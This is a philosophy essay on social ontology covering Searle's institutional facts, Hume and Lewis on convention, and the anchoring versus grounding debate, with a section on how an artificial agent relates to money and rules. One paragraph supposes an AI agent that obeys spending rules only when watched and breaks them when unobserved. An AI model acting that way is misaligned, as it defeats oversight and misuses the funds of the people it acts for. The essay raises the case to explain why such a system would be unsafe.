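# Are Social Facts and Conventions Genuine Facts for an Artificial Agent?

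## What the question asks

Social facts are facts that hold at least partly because of what the people in a group think, accept or do. For example, it is a social fact that a certain piece of green paper is a twenty-dollar bill. A chemist could describe the paper completely without mentioning that it is money. In *Social Ontology* (2006), the philosopher John Searle explains why it is money by a long legal story about the US Treasury and, more fundamentally, by the attitudes of the people who earn and spend such bills, who must regard the paper as money for it to be money.

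Marriages, national borders and rules of politeness have the same character, and philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether it makes them less than real. The argument now belongs to a field called social ontology, and it can have practical consequences. Epstein's *Social Ontology* (2025) opens with a 1992 case in the High Court of Australia. Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people, whose community had lived on Mer Island since before the British arrived, sought title to its land. The judges considered the islanders' permanent buildings, their named villages and their customs about who lived where, and ruled that native title could exist. To reach such a ruling, a court needs some view of what it is to own land.

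An artificial agent is an AI system that forms expectations about the world and chooses actions. Many such agents run on language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to answer and act. Such an agent may have to predict whether a shopkeeper will take a twenty-dollar bill, or spend the bill on somebody's behalf. The question is whether money and marriage are genuine facts for an agent with no stake in human customs, or only fuzzy abstractions that a sufficiently accurate picture of the world could drop. Calling them "only fuzzy abstractions" combines four separate complaints, and how much each one matters depends on what the agent is doing.

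### The basic terms

A *brute fact* would hold whatever anyone thought. Examples are a coin's mass and the snow near Mount Everest's summit. Searle's rough test is whether the fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. The gravitational attraction between the earth and the moon passes. Searle concedes that the test gives the wrong result for some facts about minds. A headache fails because it needs someone to have it, but it is still a brute fact because it does not need a community to recognise it as a headache.

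A *social fact* depends on a group, and the dependence has to be more than historical. In *Social Entities*, Thomasson gives the example of Mount Trashmore, a hill that city workers made by covering an old landfill. People caused the hill, but a hill just like it could exist without them, so it is not a social entity. Money, by contrast, makes no sense in a world that never contained anyone to accept it.

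An *institutional fact* is a social fact that holds under collectively accepted rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". When a group uses a fallen log as a bench, that is already a social fact, but the log can serve as a bench mostly because of its shape. If the group also treats an ankle-deep river as the edge of its territory, the river is a border because of the group's collective acceptance of such a rule, a shared attitude of treating the river as having that status, and not because of anything in the water. Searle calls this a constitutive rule because it creates the status it describes. The bill's being legal tender is a standard example of an institutional fact.

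Even a simple purchase can depend on many such facts. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, describes ordering a beer in a Paris café. The waiter hands over a beer owned by the restaurant that employs him. The restaurant operates under a government licence and has to post its prices. The American customer may sit there only because he entered France legally on a valid passport. A film could record every movement in the scene without showing any of these facts.

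Some social facts need no rule of their own, or even a word for them. Thomasson points out that a society can go through recessions, or hire and promote with a bias against women, before anyone in it has the concept of a recession or of gender discrimination. Individual sales and hirings depend on accepted rules, and together they produce the larger pattern as a by-product. Recession, money, and race as a society practises it are *social kinds*, meaning categories of people, things or events that exist through social life.

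A *convention* is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when a different regularity would also have worked. Driving on the right is the standard example. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea an exact definition. A *norm* is a shared standard for what people may or must do, usually enforced by approval or rebuke. For example, people in a queue wait their turn and glare at anyone who doesn't.

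These categories overlap a good deal. Driving on the right is a convention, and it is also a norm, since other drivers will rebuke anyone on the wrong side. Where a statute requires it, it is also an institutional fact that a driver on the wrong side has committed an offence. But a practice can belong to one category without belonging to another. A ban on cruelty is a norm but hardly a convention, because no rival practice would have done as well. Two people rowing a boat may fall into a rhythm, which is a small convention, long before either feels entitled to scold the other for missing a stroke.

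Philosophers also disagree about where the social begins, though not over money, marriage or borders. Searle's definition covers any fact involving the shared attitudes of two or more human or animal agents, so it includes a wolf pack hunting as well as a supreme court handing down a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) reports that Margaret Gilbert, who thinks genuine sociality requires joint commitment, hesitates to count even crowds as social, and that some writers deny there is any criterion for what is social.

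### Nature, custom and resistance

The Greeks contrasted *phusis*, nature, with *nomos*, which covers both law and unwritten custom. The Sophists, professional teachers of the fifth century BCE, applied this contrast to justice, slavery, language and religion. As Rachel Barney recounts in *Nomos and Phusis* (2005), Antiphon held that justice is a matter of custom and that one should observe it when there are witnesses and otherwise follow nature. An anonymous contemporary argued instead that human nature itself gives law its authority. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle derived the Greek word for money, *nomisma*, from *nomos*, reasoning that money exists by law and people can change it and make it useless. Democritus took the idea furthest, holding that colours and tastes exist by convention and that in reality there are only atoms and the void. Barney glosses "conventional"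 here as "mind-dependent, or merely apparent". Calling money mind-dependent is very different from calling it merely apparent, but people still move from one claim to the other.

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of a 1740 treatise, David Hume explained how a convention could arise without anyone establishing it. Two men row a boat in time without having promised each other anything. Each sees that keeping stroke is in his interest as long as the other does the same, and each can see that the other knows this. Repetition makes both more confident. Hume thought that property, language and the use of gold and silver as money developed slowly in the same way, as people learned the disadvantages of breaking the pattern. Promises could not be the foundation, because promising is itself one of the practices that needs explaining.

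Hume explained where social facts come from, and the French sociologist Émile Durkheim proposed a test for recognising them. In *What is a Social Fact?* (1982), a chapter that first appeared in French in the 1890s, he argued that a social fact resists the individual who tries to go against it. The resistance may be a formal penalty, or the laughter and coldness that greet a person who ignores local custom in dress. It need not involve anyone's disapproval. Durkheim observes that an industrialist is free to use the methods of the previous century but would certainly be ruined, and that nobody forces a Frenchman to use the legal currency but he would fail if he tried to do without it.

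The test shows that social facts are not private fancies. Thomasson extends it from the individual to the group, since a whole society may deplore the state of its economy without the economy improving. But the test does not show that the beliefs involved in a social practice are true. Durkheim's own examples include religious dogmas, and a community can punish people for denying a god who does not exist. The dissenter in that case runs up against the practice of believing and punishing, which is real even though the belief is false. Someone who thinks money is a shared fiction can therefore accept everything Durkheim says about the penalties for ignoring it.

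Elizabeth Anscombe introduced the term "brute fact" to this discussion in *On Brute Facts* (1958). In her example, a customer orders potatoes, the grocer delivers them and sends a bill, and the customer then owes the grocer money. Anscombe argued that, given the institution of buying and selling, the debt consists in nothing beyond the ordering, the delivery and the bill. These events normally amount to a debt, but they would not if the transaction were a scene in an amateur film, and nobody can list in advance every circumstance that would make such a difference. The same relation holds between more basic facts. That the grocer supplied potatoes is brute relative to the debt, and that he left them at the house is brute relative to his supplying them, because he would not have supplied them if he had arranged for someone to take them away again soon afterwards.

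Anscombe used "brute" as a comparative term. Searle made the contrast absolute, so that institutional facts need human institutions in order to exist and brute facts do not. It is Searle's version that raises the question of reality, because it divides the world into what would exist without institutions and what would not. Anscombe's version is a useful corrective. It suggests that a debt for potatoes is not some further thing that exists apart from their delivery, and also that no finite list of physical events is enough to guarantee a debt.

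### Four charges in one phrase

A person who calls money only a fuzzy abstraction may mean that it depends on minds, that it is a fiction, that it is a pattern only creatures like us would pick out, or that it has no precise boundaries. These claims are independent, as an example of each shows.

The charge that social facts depend on minds is the most plainly true. There would be no checkmates if nobody accepted the rules of chess. Yet the result of a chess game is exact, as is the 3–2 baseball score in Searle's example. The result is also not a fiction, because a player who has lost has still lost even if they don't believe it. Even a machine whose only task was to predict which player would collect the prize money would benefit from tracking who won. Searle explains how a fact can depend on minds without being a matter of opinion by separating two senses of "objective".

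Calling money a fiction makes the stronger claim that money does not exist and that sentences about it are, strictly speaking, false. Thomasson expresses this worry by asking whether social entities are as illusory as the creatures in made-up stories. A thing can fail to exist without being mind-dependent or vague. For example, some nineteenth-century astronomers explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, nearer the sun. Vulcan does not exist, but it was supposed to be an ordinary lump of matter on a calculable path, and astronomers of any species could have looked for it. Calling social facts fictions can also conflict with other judgments people make. Epstein allows that property might turn out to be a "mass illusion", but adds that anyone who accuses lawyers and legislators of cynicism over native title is already somewhat committed to the existence of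 genuine property rights, which the law can get wrong.

The third charge is that social categories describe something real that other kinds of minds might not have noticed. Light with wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres, for example, would exist even if nothing had ever evolved eyes, and those limits are exact. But the only reason to separate that band from the rest of the spectrum is that human eyes respond to roughly that part of it. A creature that saw by radio waves would have no use for the category. Marriage may likewise be a real regularity in human behaviour that an intelligence with other interests would never have treated as a category.

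Both natural and social facts can be vague. A mountain has no exact line where it stops and the plain begins, yet it would exist even if nobody had ever lived. In *Some Farther Considerations With Regard To Justice*, Hume says that in many of the finer questions of property law there is properly no truth or falsehood on either side, and that the judge's preference often rests on taste and imagination. But the same essay treats it as beyond doubt that this coat and this horse are mine, since borderline cases in an institution don't make the ordinary ones uncertain.

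Each charge therefore has to be tested against particular social facts, and the results will vary. Friendship and legal tender are both mind-dependent, but friendship is vague, while whether a given note is legal tender is close to exact. Witches, in the sense of women with magical powers, are fictional, but the accusations, trials and sentences were institutional facts with terrible effects. Answering one charge also does not answer the others. Proof that chess results are objective, for example, would not show that a non-human intelligence needs the concept of checkmate.

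### Three positions for an artificial agent

The other half of the question is what "for an artificial agent" means. An AI system can observe human institutions, be bound by their rules when it acts, or help sustain them by taking part.

An observer predicts what people will do. Anthropologists are in this position when they study another society, and Thomasson notes that outsiders have to discover what counts there as money or as sacred, even though the members' own attitudes settle it. A system that forecasts whether shops will accept a worn banknote does similar work. It needs no attitude towards money, and could even class money as a delusion if it still predicted people's behaviour correctly. It should also give a rule only as much weight as people do, so if the speed limit is 30 and everyone drives at 40, it should forecast 40.

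For an actor, the limit is still 30. An agent that buys supplies from a company's account is bound by the company's spending rules, even for purchases that nobody will ever check. A system could know that people call something forbidden without having a reason not to do it. It might then behave much as Antiphon advised, keeping to human rules in front of witnesses and dropping them otherwise. Such a system might understand the rules perfectly, but it would not be safe to let it use the account unsupervised.

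A participant, unlike an observer, can change the fact it is forecasting. If an observer wrongly forecasts that shops will refuse a banknote, the note keeps circulating. But if the systems that handle most of a country's payments act on the same forecast and refuse the note themselves, it may well stop working as money, and the forecast would then come true.

Whether a machine can be a full participant depends partly on which account of social facts is right. Searle's definition mentions only human and animal agents, which leaves machines outside the group whose acceptance creates a social fact. Hume's account seems to require less. Each of his two rowers pulls expecting the other to keep pulling, and a person could come to rely on a machine at the other oar in the same way. But Hume's rowers also sense a common interest, and it is not obvious that a machine does. Even on Searle's stricter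 view, a machine that refuses banknotes can change what the people around it will accept. So a participant cannot treat a social fact simply as something to get right, as an observer can, because its own conduct helps determine whether the fact continues to hold.

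## How a fact can depend on minds and still be objective

Nobody disputes that money depends on minds. The dispute is over what follows from it. A sceptic who thinks it disqualifies money from being a matter of fact can argue in three premises:

1. Institutional facts, such as a note's being legal tender, depend on people's attitudes.
2. Whatever depends on people's attitudes is subjective.
3. What is subjective is not a fact.

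If all three premises are true, there are no institutional facts. Searle admits that he is drawn to this conclusion. In a passage that Thomasson quotes, he imagines someone looking at banknotes and wedding ceremonies and protesting, "Surely when you get down to brass tacks, these are not real facts". He answers that the word "subjective" changes meaning between the second premise and the third.

### Two senses of "subjective"

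Searle distinguishes two senses of "subjective" and "objective". The ontological sense describes how a thing exists. A pain is subjective in this sense because it exists only while somebody feels it, whereas a mountain is objective. The epistemic sense describes judgements, and Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, explains it with two examples. "Gold is more beautiful than copper" is a subjective judgement because it depends on the taste of whoever makes it. "Copper is cheaper than gold" is an objective one, and anybody who denies it is wrong. The judgement about price is objective even though prices exist only among people who trade and would vanish if there were no minds.

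The two distinctions cut across each other, which gives four combinations.

| | The subject matter exists whatever anyone thinks | The subject matter exists only because of minds |
|---|---|---|
| **True or false whatever the judge feels** | There is snow near the summit of Everest. | Copper is cheaper than gold. This note is legal tender. The patient has a headache. |
| **Depends on the judge's taste** | Gold is more beautiful than copper. | Chess is a more elegant game than draughts. |

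The sceptic's argument looks valid only because its second and third premises both use the word "subjective". Neither meaning of the word makes both premises true. If it means that a thing's existence depends on minds, the third premise is false, since it can be a plain fact that a patient has a headache. If it means that the truth of a judgement depends on someone's attitudes, the second premise is false, because a note is still legal tender when somebody dislikes it.

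Searle defines an epistemically objective judgement as one whose truth is independent of "anybody's attitudes or feelings" about the facts in question. Read literally, that would exclude judgements about money, which depends on many people's attitudes. Thomasson's explanation is that the attitudes a social fact depends on need not be about that fact. A recession, for example, can happen in a society that has no concept of one. The explanation works less well where the attitudes are about the fact itself, as when a tribe takes a river to be its border. One member of the tribe can still be mistaken about where the border is. Whether the whole tribe can be mistaken is harder to say, and depends on how acceptance creates a border.

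### From shared acceptance to legal power

Two strangers walking side by side to the station each intend to get there, but two friends walking there together each have a further intention, that *we* go. Searle thinks institutions rest on shared attitudes of this "we" form, although some philosophers try to explain institutions by individual incentives alone. Accepting something collectively does not require approving of it. Lawson (2015) points out in *Comparing Conceptions of Social Ontology* that people need only share the belief that an arrangement holds and be willing, for the time being, to go along with it. For example, a tenant who despises landlords can still accept that a landlord owns the flat.

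People also give things functions. In one of Searle's examples, a tribe builds a wall to keep its neighbours out. Over the years the wall crumbles into a line of stones that anyone could step over, but the line still keeps the neighbours out because both sides go on treating it as the boundary. Searle calls this a status function, a function that an object can perform only because people recognise it as having a certain status.

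Searle summarizes how this happens with the rule "X counts as Y in context C." For example, paper of a certain pattern issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). The form is regular enough that programmers have written such rules into software. Searle contrasts these constitutive rules with rules that only regulate something people could do anyway. The rules of chess are constitutive because nobody could play chess before they existed, whereas table manners regulate eating, which people already did.

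On Searle's account, every status function affects what people may or must do, because it carries what he calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties and permissions. The owner of a banknote, for example, can use it to pay taxes. Lawson adds that these powers come in matching pairs, so a lecturer's right to borrow from the university library corresponds to a librarian's duty to lend.

Statuses can also build on other statuses. A person counts as a citizen, and a citizen can then count as president. The context in the rule may also be institutional. In California, saying certain words counts as marrying only in the presence of a qualified official, and another rule determines who is a qualified official.

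A small payment shows how quickly the layers add up. Suppose a customer owes a grocer twenty dollars for potatoes.

1. A sheet of paper carries certain marks in ink. A chemist could confirm this without knowing what the marks are for.
2. The sheet came from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, and by a rule that Americans accept, such a sheet counts as a twenty-dollar bill.
3. A twenty-dollar bill counts as legal tender, so its owner has the power to settle debts with it.
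4. The customer slides the bill across the counter. Because he owns the bill and owes the grocer twenty dollars, this movement of his hand counts as payment.
5. The payment discharges the debt. The grocer loses the right to demand the money, and the customer loses the duty to hand it over.

Each step after the first also relies on institutions outside the list. The Bureau is a government office, the customer's ownership of the bill depends on how he got it, and the debt depends on an earlier sale. People can be mistaken about any of these. If the sheet came from a forger's press, the second step fails, and the customer still owes the twenty dollars even though he and the grocer both believe the debt is paid.

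### Discovering what people have made

Thomasson describes four ways in which social facts can be discovered, even if people create them by accepting them. The simplest is that the discoverer may be an outsider, like an anthropologist studying another society.

Members of a society can also fail to notice what their own rules imply. Thomasson takes an example from Arthurian legend, in which a community accepts that whoever pulls the sword from the stone is king. If a passing foreigner pulls it out when nobody is looking, the community has a rightful king without knowing it. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, discusses Searle's example of a ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press through a crack in the floorboards. It is a ten-dollar bill even though no one has ever thought about it.

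People can also discover why their institutions exist, which they often misunderstand. The subjects of a king may believe that God appointed him, when he is king only because they accept him as king. Thomasson notes that such false stories help keep people obedient, and that much of what social scientists call critique consists of exposing them. Discovering the real basis of the king's authority need not change the fact that he is king, though it could threaten his rule.

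The by-products of institutions, such as recessions, patterns of settlement and discrimination in hiring, are the richest source of facts that depend on minds and are still objective. No rule creates them by definition, so people can't discover them just by knowing the rules. Economists have to collect figures on output and employment, much as meteorologists collect figures on rainfall. A whole society may be wrong in believing that its economy is doing well.

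### Where a whole community can be wrong

Thomasson's account also identifies exactly what a community cannot be wrong about. If its members collectively accept that a particular river is their border, they can be neither mistaken about this nor ignorant of it, since their acceptance makes it their border. If they instead accept a general rule, such as the rule about the sword, they cannot be mistaken in thinking that pulling out the sword is enough to make someone king. But they can be mistaken about whether anyone has pulled it out, and therefore about whether they have a king and who he is.

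This protection from error covers only the content of the rule, not its origins or consequences. In another of Thomasson's examples, a society accepts that anyone convicted of three crimes goes to prison for life, and is later dismayed to find how many prisoners it has. Regret alone will not lower that number, so the society has to change the rule or reduce the number of people who commit a third crime.

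In their 2003 exchange, the philosopher Barry Smith tested Searle's theory on this point with the case of a murderer who kills the owner of a house, hides her body and tampers with the land register, so that everyone believes the house is his. Smith argued that the murderer *counts as* the owner without being the owner, so Searle cannot explain being an owner as counting as one. Searle replied that people accept certain criteria for owning a house, and that these criteria should prevail over a mistaken belief about who meets them. He would say the same about forged dollars that fool everybody in Albania. This seems right, and it brings ownership under Thomasson's general rules. People accept rules for how someone comes to own a house, and the murderer has not met them.

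Smith raised the harder case of land that India and China each count as their own. If neither country's criteria have priority, there may be no fact about whose territory it is. This didn't worry Searle, who said he was describing the structure of such disputes, which judges, lawyers and perhaps eventually armies have to settle. That is a fair defence of his theory, but it means an observer can know everything about what each side accepts and still be unable to say whose land it is.

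Khalidi thinks that Searle gives communities too much authority even over individual cases. Searle had written that if a huge cocktail party in Paris got out of hand and killed more people than the Battle of Austerlitz, it would still not be a war, because part of being a war is that people think it is one. Khalidi replies that a bystander or a judge could correctly call the event a brawl, even if all the guests firmly insisted that it was a party. Similarly, an undeclared border skirmish could drag on until it became a war, even if nobody at the time saw it as one. Historians would decide whether it was a war by looking at troop numbers, casualties and how long the fighting lasted.

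Khalidi sorts social kinds by whether people must have the concept for the kind to exist, and whether they must apply it to each instance. Recession and racism require neither. Money and war require that some people have the concept, but a particular note can be money, or a particular conflict a war, without anyone recognizing it as such. Only kinds such as *prime minister* and *permanent resident* require that somebody recognize each instance, and that is usually up to officials rather than society at large. If immigration officials turn down an applicant because they wrongly believe she has a criminal record, she is usually not a permanent resident, despite their mistake. Certain officials therefore come closer than anyone else to being infallible about social facts, but only about who has the status. They can still be wrong about the reasons for granting or refusing it.

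The functions of money set a further limit on what agreement can achieve. Khalidi quotes the philosopher Francesco Guala's view that what counts as money depends on the causal properties of whatever performs the functions of money, and not merely on collective acceptance. Ice would make poor money in a warm country even if everyone there agreed to use it. Larue defends Searle by distinguishing what money is from how well it works. No currency performs every function well for everybody, and nobody stopped calling dollars money after the financial crisis of 2007. Both sides have a point, because the word "money" covers both a legal status and an economic role. A legislature with the authority to make a note legal tender cannot be mistaken in thinking that it has done so, but it can be badly mistaken about whether people will trade with the note.

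Money's economic role also gives researchers something to study that no single society controls. In *Social Kinds*, Guala argues that kinds defined by several functions let social scientists draw inferences across societies with no shared history, and one of his two examples comes from monetary economics. An economist's findings about money in one country may therefore also hold in another whose people had never heard of the first.

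Many philosophers have required natural kinds, the categories that science discovers, to be independent of minds. Ereshefsky (2019), in *Natural Kinds Mind Independence and Defeasibility*, proposes dropping that requirement, since even the natural sciences study kinds that depend on human thought. He would instead require a classification to be defeasible, meaning that investigators' findings could overturn it. Recession passes this test easily. A purely legal category seems to fail it, because the law sets its defining conditions. Khalidi imagines legislators who require permanent residents to be able to swim a hundred metres underwater. Every permanent resident would then be a strong swimmer, and sociologists would have no need to investigate why. But even a legal category can acquire features that nobody wrote into it. Khalidi cites official figures showing that virtually all of the 1.8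 million or so immigrants who reached Canada in the 1990s settled in one of its 27 large urban areas, a pattern that no rule required and that could be discovered only by counting.

### Statuses with nothing underneath

Searle's formula always includes an X, the thing or event to which people attach the status. Smith objected that much of the social world has no X. Searle had suggested that the X in a bank account is a magnetic trace on a computer disk, but Smith replied that no one can buy anything with a magnetic trace. The trace records the money but is not the money, just as an IOU is not the debt it records. Some debts have no record. Smith also described a family that acquired a Dutch painting a century ago and lost track of it for ninety years, until investigators established the family's claim. The family owned the painting throughout, although no document recorded this.

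Searle accepted the point about computers, conceding that traces on a disk and credit cards represent money but are not themselves money. He denied that this undermined the rest of the theory. If someone makes a promise on Tuesday, the obligation lasts through Thursday, though the sound of the words is gone. The X in the formula, here the spoken words, is needed to create the status but not to maintain it. He also described the formula as a useful mnemonic that the theory could do without, since the powers that people recognise are what matter. According to Larue, he later concluded that having a thousand dollars in the bank simply is having certain powers to buy and to pay.

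Larue thinks Searle conceded too quickly, because bank records are physically stored on computers, and if every bank lost every record, the money in the accounts would be gone. The usual reply is that copying a bank's records a hundred times does not make its customers a hundred times richer. Larue answers that people also sign employment contracts in two or three copies and have only one job. But this example seems to support Smith, because the job is plainly not the sheets of paper. And if money would disappear along with its records, that shows only that it depends on them, as a life depends on a heart, not that it is identical to them.

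Who wins this dispute matters little to the sceptic's argument. Even if bank money is a power with no underlying object, an account's owner can be wrong about the balance, and the bank will refuse a payment the balance doesn't cover. Brute facts are still involved too, such as the spoken promise or the keystrokes that opened the account. On that view, Searle has to give up the idea that every institutional fact rests on a physical object.

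Thomasson raises a related difficulty for Searle's view that institutions give new statuses to old objects without creating new objects. That view fits a river that becomes a border, but not a law or a company such as Microsoft, because no earlier object became the law or the company. Thomasson therefore adds another form of rule, under which people accept that if certain conditions hold, a new thing exists. For example, if Congress passes a bill and the president signs it, there is a new law, which survives even if someone burns the signed paper.

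Searle distrusts talk of social objects. Alone in his room, he says, he is a citizen, a state employee, a licensed driver and a taxpayer, and there is still only one object there. His example works because every item on the list is a description of him. It would not work for a company, which can outlive its founders and all its paperwork, and Searle himself says that a corporation may be just a set of status functions with no physical realisation. Lawson goes further than Thomasson and treats whole communities as real entities with causal powers. Bricks arranged as a house can shelter people, which the same bricks in a heap could not, and Lawson thinks that rights and duties arrange people in a similar way. The three disagree about how many things there are, but they all accept that it can be a plain fact that a company owes its suppliers money.

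### Whether "subjective" is the right word

Some critics agree with Searle that the sceptic is wrong but think he conceded too much by calling social things subjective in any sense. Khalidi doubts that social things can be subjective in their existence while facts about them are objective. Sherlock Holmes exists only in people's minds, and it is not an objective fact about the world that he lived at 221B Baker Street. Khalidi argues that if money were subjective in its existence in the way that Holmes is, facts about money would not be objective either.

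A defender of Searle can point out that a headache exists only because somebody feels it, yet a doctor who says that the patient has no headache may be wrong. Khalidi would agree about the headache, but he would conclude that depending on a mind does not make a thing less objective in the first place. Tigers and larvae could not exist without life, and nobody considers them less objective for being "life-dependent". Minds are also part of nature, so he regards mind-dependence as a "red herring".

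Being partly made up of attitudes does not stop money from being real. A sceptic might object that minds merely cause things like polyethylene and dog breeds to exist, whereas attitudes are part of what money is. Khalidi answers that beliefs, desires and depressions are made up of mental states if anything is. The sceptic's test would therefore wrongly count depression as unreal, along with unicorns.

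Searle and Khalidi reject different steps of the sceptic's argument. Searle accepts that money is subjective in one sense but denies that this stops it from being a matter of fact. Khalidi denies that depending on minds makes anything subjective. Khalidi's reply is clearer because it avoids calling money subjective, which is easily misunderstood, but Searle's explains why so many people find the sceptic's argument convincing.

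In *Unfair to Social Facts*, Simon Smith argues more radically that Searle's puzzle about how subjective attitudes can create objective facts comes from bad definitions, because Searle treats "objective" as another word for "mind-independent". Following the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, Smith proposes that objectivity is a matter of theory and reason, as opposed to immediate experience. A claim is objective when any rational agent ought to recognise it. On this definition, a fact can depend on minds and still be objective. But the definition also sets a more demanding standard than Searle's. A claim about a debt would be objective only if any rational agent had grounds to accept it, including an agent that has never owed anything.

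### What makes a note a dollar, and what makes that the test

The phrase "depends on attitudes" in the sceptic's first premise can mean two things. Hawley (2016), in *Comments on Brian Epstein's The Ant Trap*, explains the difference with a dollar bill she calls Billy. Billy is a dollar because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing printed it. We can also ask why coming from the Bureau makes a bill a dollar, when coming from Hasbro, which makes Monopoly, does not. If Searle is right, this is because people collectively accept that bills from the Bureau are dollars. Brian Epstein calls the fact about printing a *ground* of Billy's being a dollar, and the fact about acceptance an *anchor*, because it fixes the conditions for being a dollar.

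Epstein's *Social Ontology* finds this idea as early as 1672 in the work of Samuel von Pufendorf, who discussed the source of property separately from the conditions for owning a particular thing. Pufendorf thought property arises from tacit agreement, which is why the conditions vary between societies. In some, an animal caught on another person's land belongs to whoever caught it, and in others to the landowner.

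*Anchoring versus Grounding* (Epstein 2019) applies the distinction to the trial of Ratko Mladic for war crimes. His lawyers might argue that he never ordered the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, or that ordering such a massacre is not a war crime. A judge would test the first claim by looking at what happened at Srebrenica, and the second by looking at treaties, earlier cases and the customs of states. This helps to explain how a fact can depend on minds and still be objective. Collective attitudes fix the conditions for being a dollar bill, but whether Billy meets them depends on where that piece of paper came from.

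Epstein also makes the stronger claim that grounding and anchoring are different relations and that anchors are never among the grounds. He argues from imaginary cases, such as a world that never had a Geneva Convention or an international court. That world could still have contained war criminals, provided that people there committed the relevant atrocities. If the treaties were part of what makes someone a war criminal, it could not have contained any.

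The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer agrees about the imaginary world but thinks that anchoring is a kind of grounding. He offers two ways to explain the case. The first is to treat being a war criminal as a relation between a person and a rule, so that the person can belong to the imaginary world and the rule to ours. Epstein objects that this makes it unclear which society's rule applies in each case, whereas the conditions for being a barista are the same whether we look for baristas in Italy or in ancient Egypt.

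Schaffer also suggests that people introduced the term "war criminal" by definition. If so, the treaties explain what the term means, not why Mladic fits it. Epstein responds with the example of food taboos. Americans do not eat cats, dogs or most insects, and this category existed long before anybody named it. Epstein calls it "un-American food" and points out that a world inhabited only by dogs would be full of un-American food. He argues that no definition can explain this, because there was no term to define until he coined one.

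Hawley sides with Schaffer. In her best example, humanity has died out, and Billy is still a piece of paper that the Bureau printed but is no longer a dollar. Billy seems to lose that status because the anchor is gone. Many historians likewise consider it anachronistic to call Caligula a war criminal. Hawley concludes that people sometimes judge other times by today's conditions and sometimes by the conditions in force at the time, and that neither habit proves there are two relations. Guala's *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* (2016) traces the problem to an ambiguity between particular items and the types they belong to.

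Another of Epstein's arguments seems to lead Hawley's view into a regress. Suppose that collective acceptance is part of what makes Billy a dollar, and that people accept that coming from the Bureau makes a bill a dollar. Then they accept something false, because coming from the Bureau is not enough without their acceptance. If we add their acceptance to what they accept, the same problem arises one level up. Hawley's solution is that people accept the simpler claim that bills from the Bureau are dollars, which their acceptance can help make true without a regress.

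Hawley's view fits money better, since a dollar that nobody will ever accept again hardly seems to be money. Epstein's view fits war crimes better, because lawyers and historians want a category that they can apply to people who never had it. On either view, whether Billy is a dollar today is not a matter of opinion. The choice between them affects how one should understand questions about other times or places. Genghis Khan may be a war criminal by the present law of war but not by the customs of his own century, so the question of whether he was one has no definite answer until the person asking says which standard they mean.

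Separating grounds from anchors also leaves room for disagreement about what the anchors are. Epstein (2014), in *How Many Kinds of Glue Hold the Social World Together?*, considers a community where the first person to occupy a piece of empty land owns it. Searle would say that the community collectively accepts this rule. Hume would say that its members have a convention, which consists of certain shared beliefs about how the practice benefits them all. The same person owns the land on either account. Epstein suspects that the answer varies by social kind, with some depending on acceptance and others on convention or something else.

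## What kind of fact a convention is

If Hume is right, a community can have landowners without collectively accepting a rule about ownership, because a convention is enough. People cannot have created their first language by agreeing on it, although the word "convention" suggests an agreement. Bertrand Russell joked that we can hardly imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting to decide what to call a cow. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that talk of linguistic conventions adds anything to the observation that speakers behave in regular ways. In *Convention*, Lewis (1969) answered Quine with a definition that requires no agreement, spoken or unspoken. His definition is arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026).

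### Lewis's definition

Lewis starts from *coordination problems*, in which people mainly want to fit their actions together and could do so in more than one way. One example in *Convention* comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to be cut off after three minutes. To restore the call, one person had to ring back while the other waited. Residents came to expect that the original caller would ring back. It would have worked almost as well if the person called, or the older of the two, had always done so.

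The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition in full. A regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation is a convention if these five conditions hold, and if it is common knowledge that they hold:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
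4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is an incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it.

Lewis's final version allows a few exceptions to each "everyone".

The requirement that people conform excludes rules that they announce and then ignore. The states that signed the Third Hague Convention of 1907 promised not to fight undeclared wars, but most of the wars they went on to fight were undeclared. Lewis (1976) denies that this was a convention in his sense, though people may have kept calling it one in the hope that it would become one. The requirement that people expect each other to conform excludes coincidences. If every household in a village happens to bake on Saturdays and none knows what the others do, the village has no baking convention.

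Requiring similar preferences excludes contests, where one side wins what the other loses. The fourth condition goes further by covering what people want others to do as well as what they do themselves. Lewis imagines a social circle full of nasty people who want to dress like the majority but would also like a badly dressed minority to sneer at. Even if they all dress alike and none of them would gain by changing clothes, this is not a convention, because they wish somebody else would dress differently.

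A convention must have an alternative, which excludes things that people would do however others behaved, such as eating and sleeping. Lewis says procreation by copulation is not a convention for the same reason, since many people would prefer it even if most others used artificial insemination. The alternative need not be equally good. Oberlin's convention that the original caller rings back was slightly more convenient than the other options, since the caller might still remember the number.

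A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This condition excludes an office where everyone wears a tie only to match the others but thinks the others simply like ties. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, points out that Lewis's account is built on having reason to believe something, which is less than knowing it. A motorist who has driven all over the United States and never seen anyone keep left has reason to think that an oncoming driver has had much the same experience, even if the two have never seen the same cars. The account therefore need not require people to think through every level, and Lewis himself doubted that they often have expectations beyond about the fourth.

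### The driving game

Two cars approach each other on a narrow road. The table gives the payoff to one driver, and the other driver's payoff is the same.

| | The other driver keeps right | The other driver keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep right** | 1 | 0 |
| **You keep left** | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be the share of other drivers you expect to keep right. Your average payoff is then *p* if you keep right and 1 − *p* if you keep left. Keeping right is better if *p* > 1 − *p*, that is, if you expect more than half of the others to keep right.

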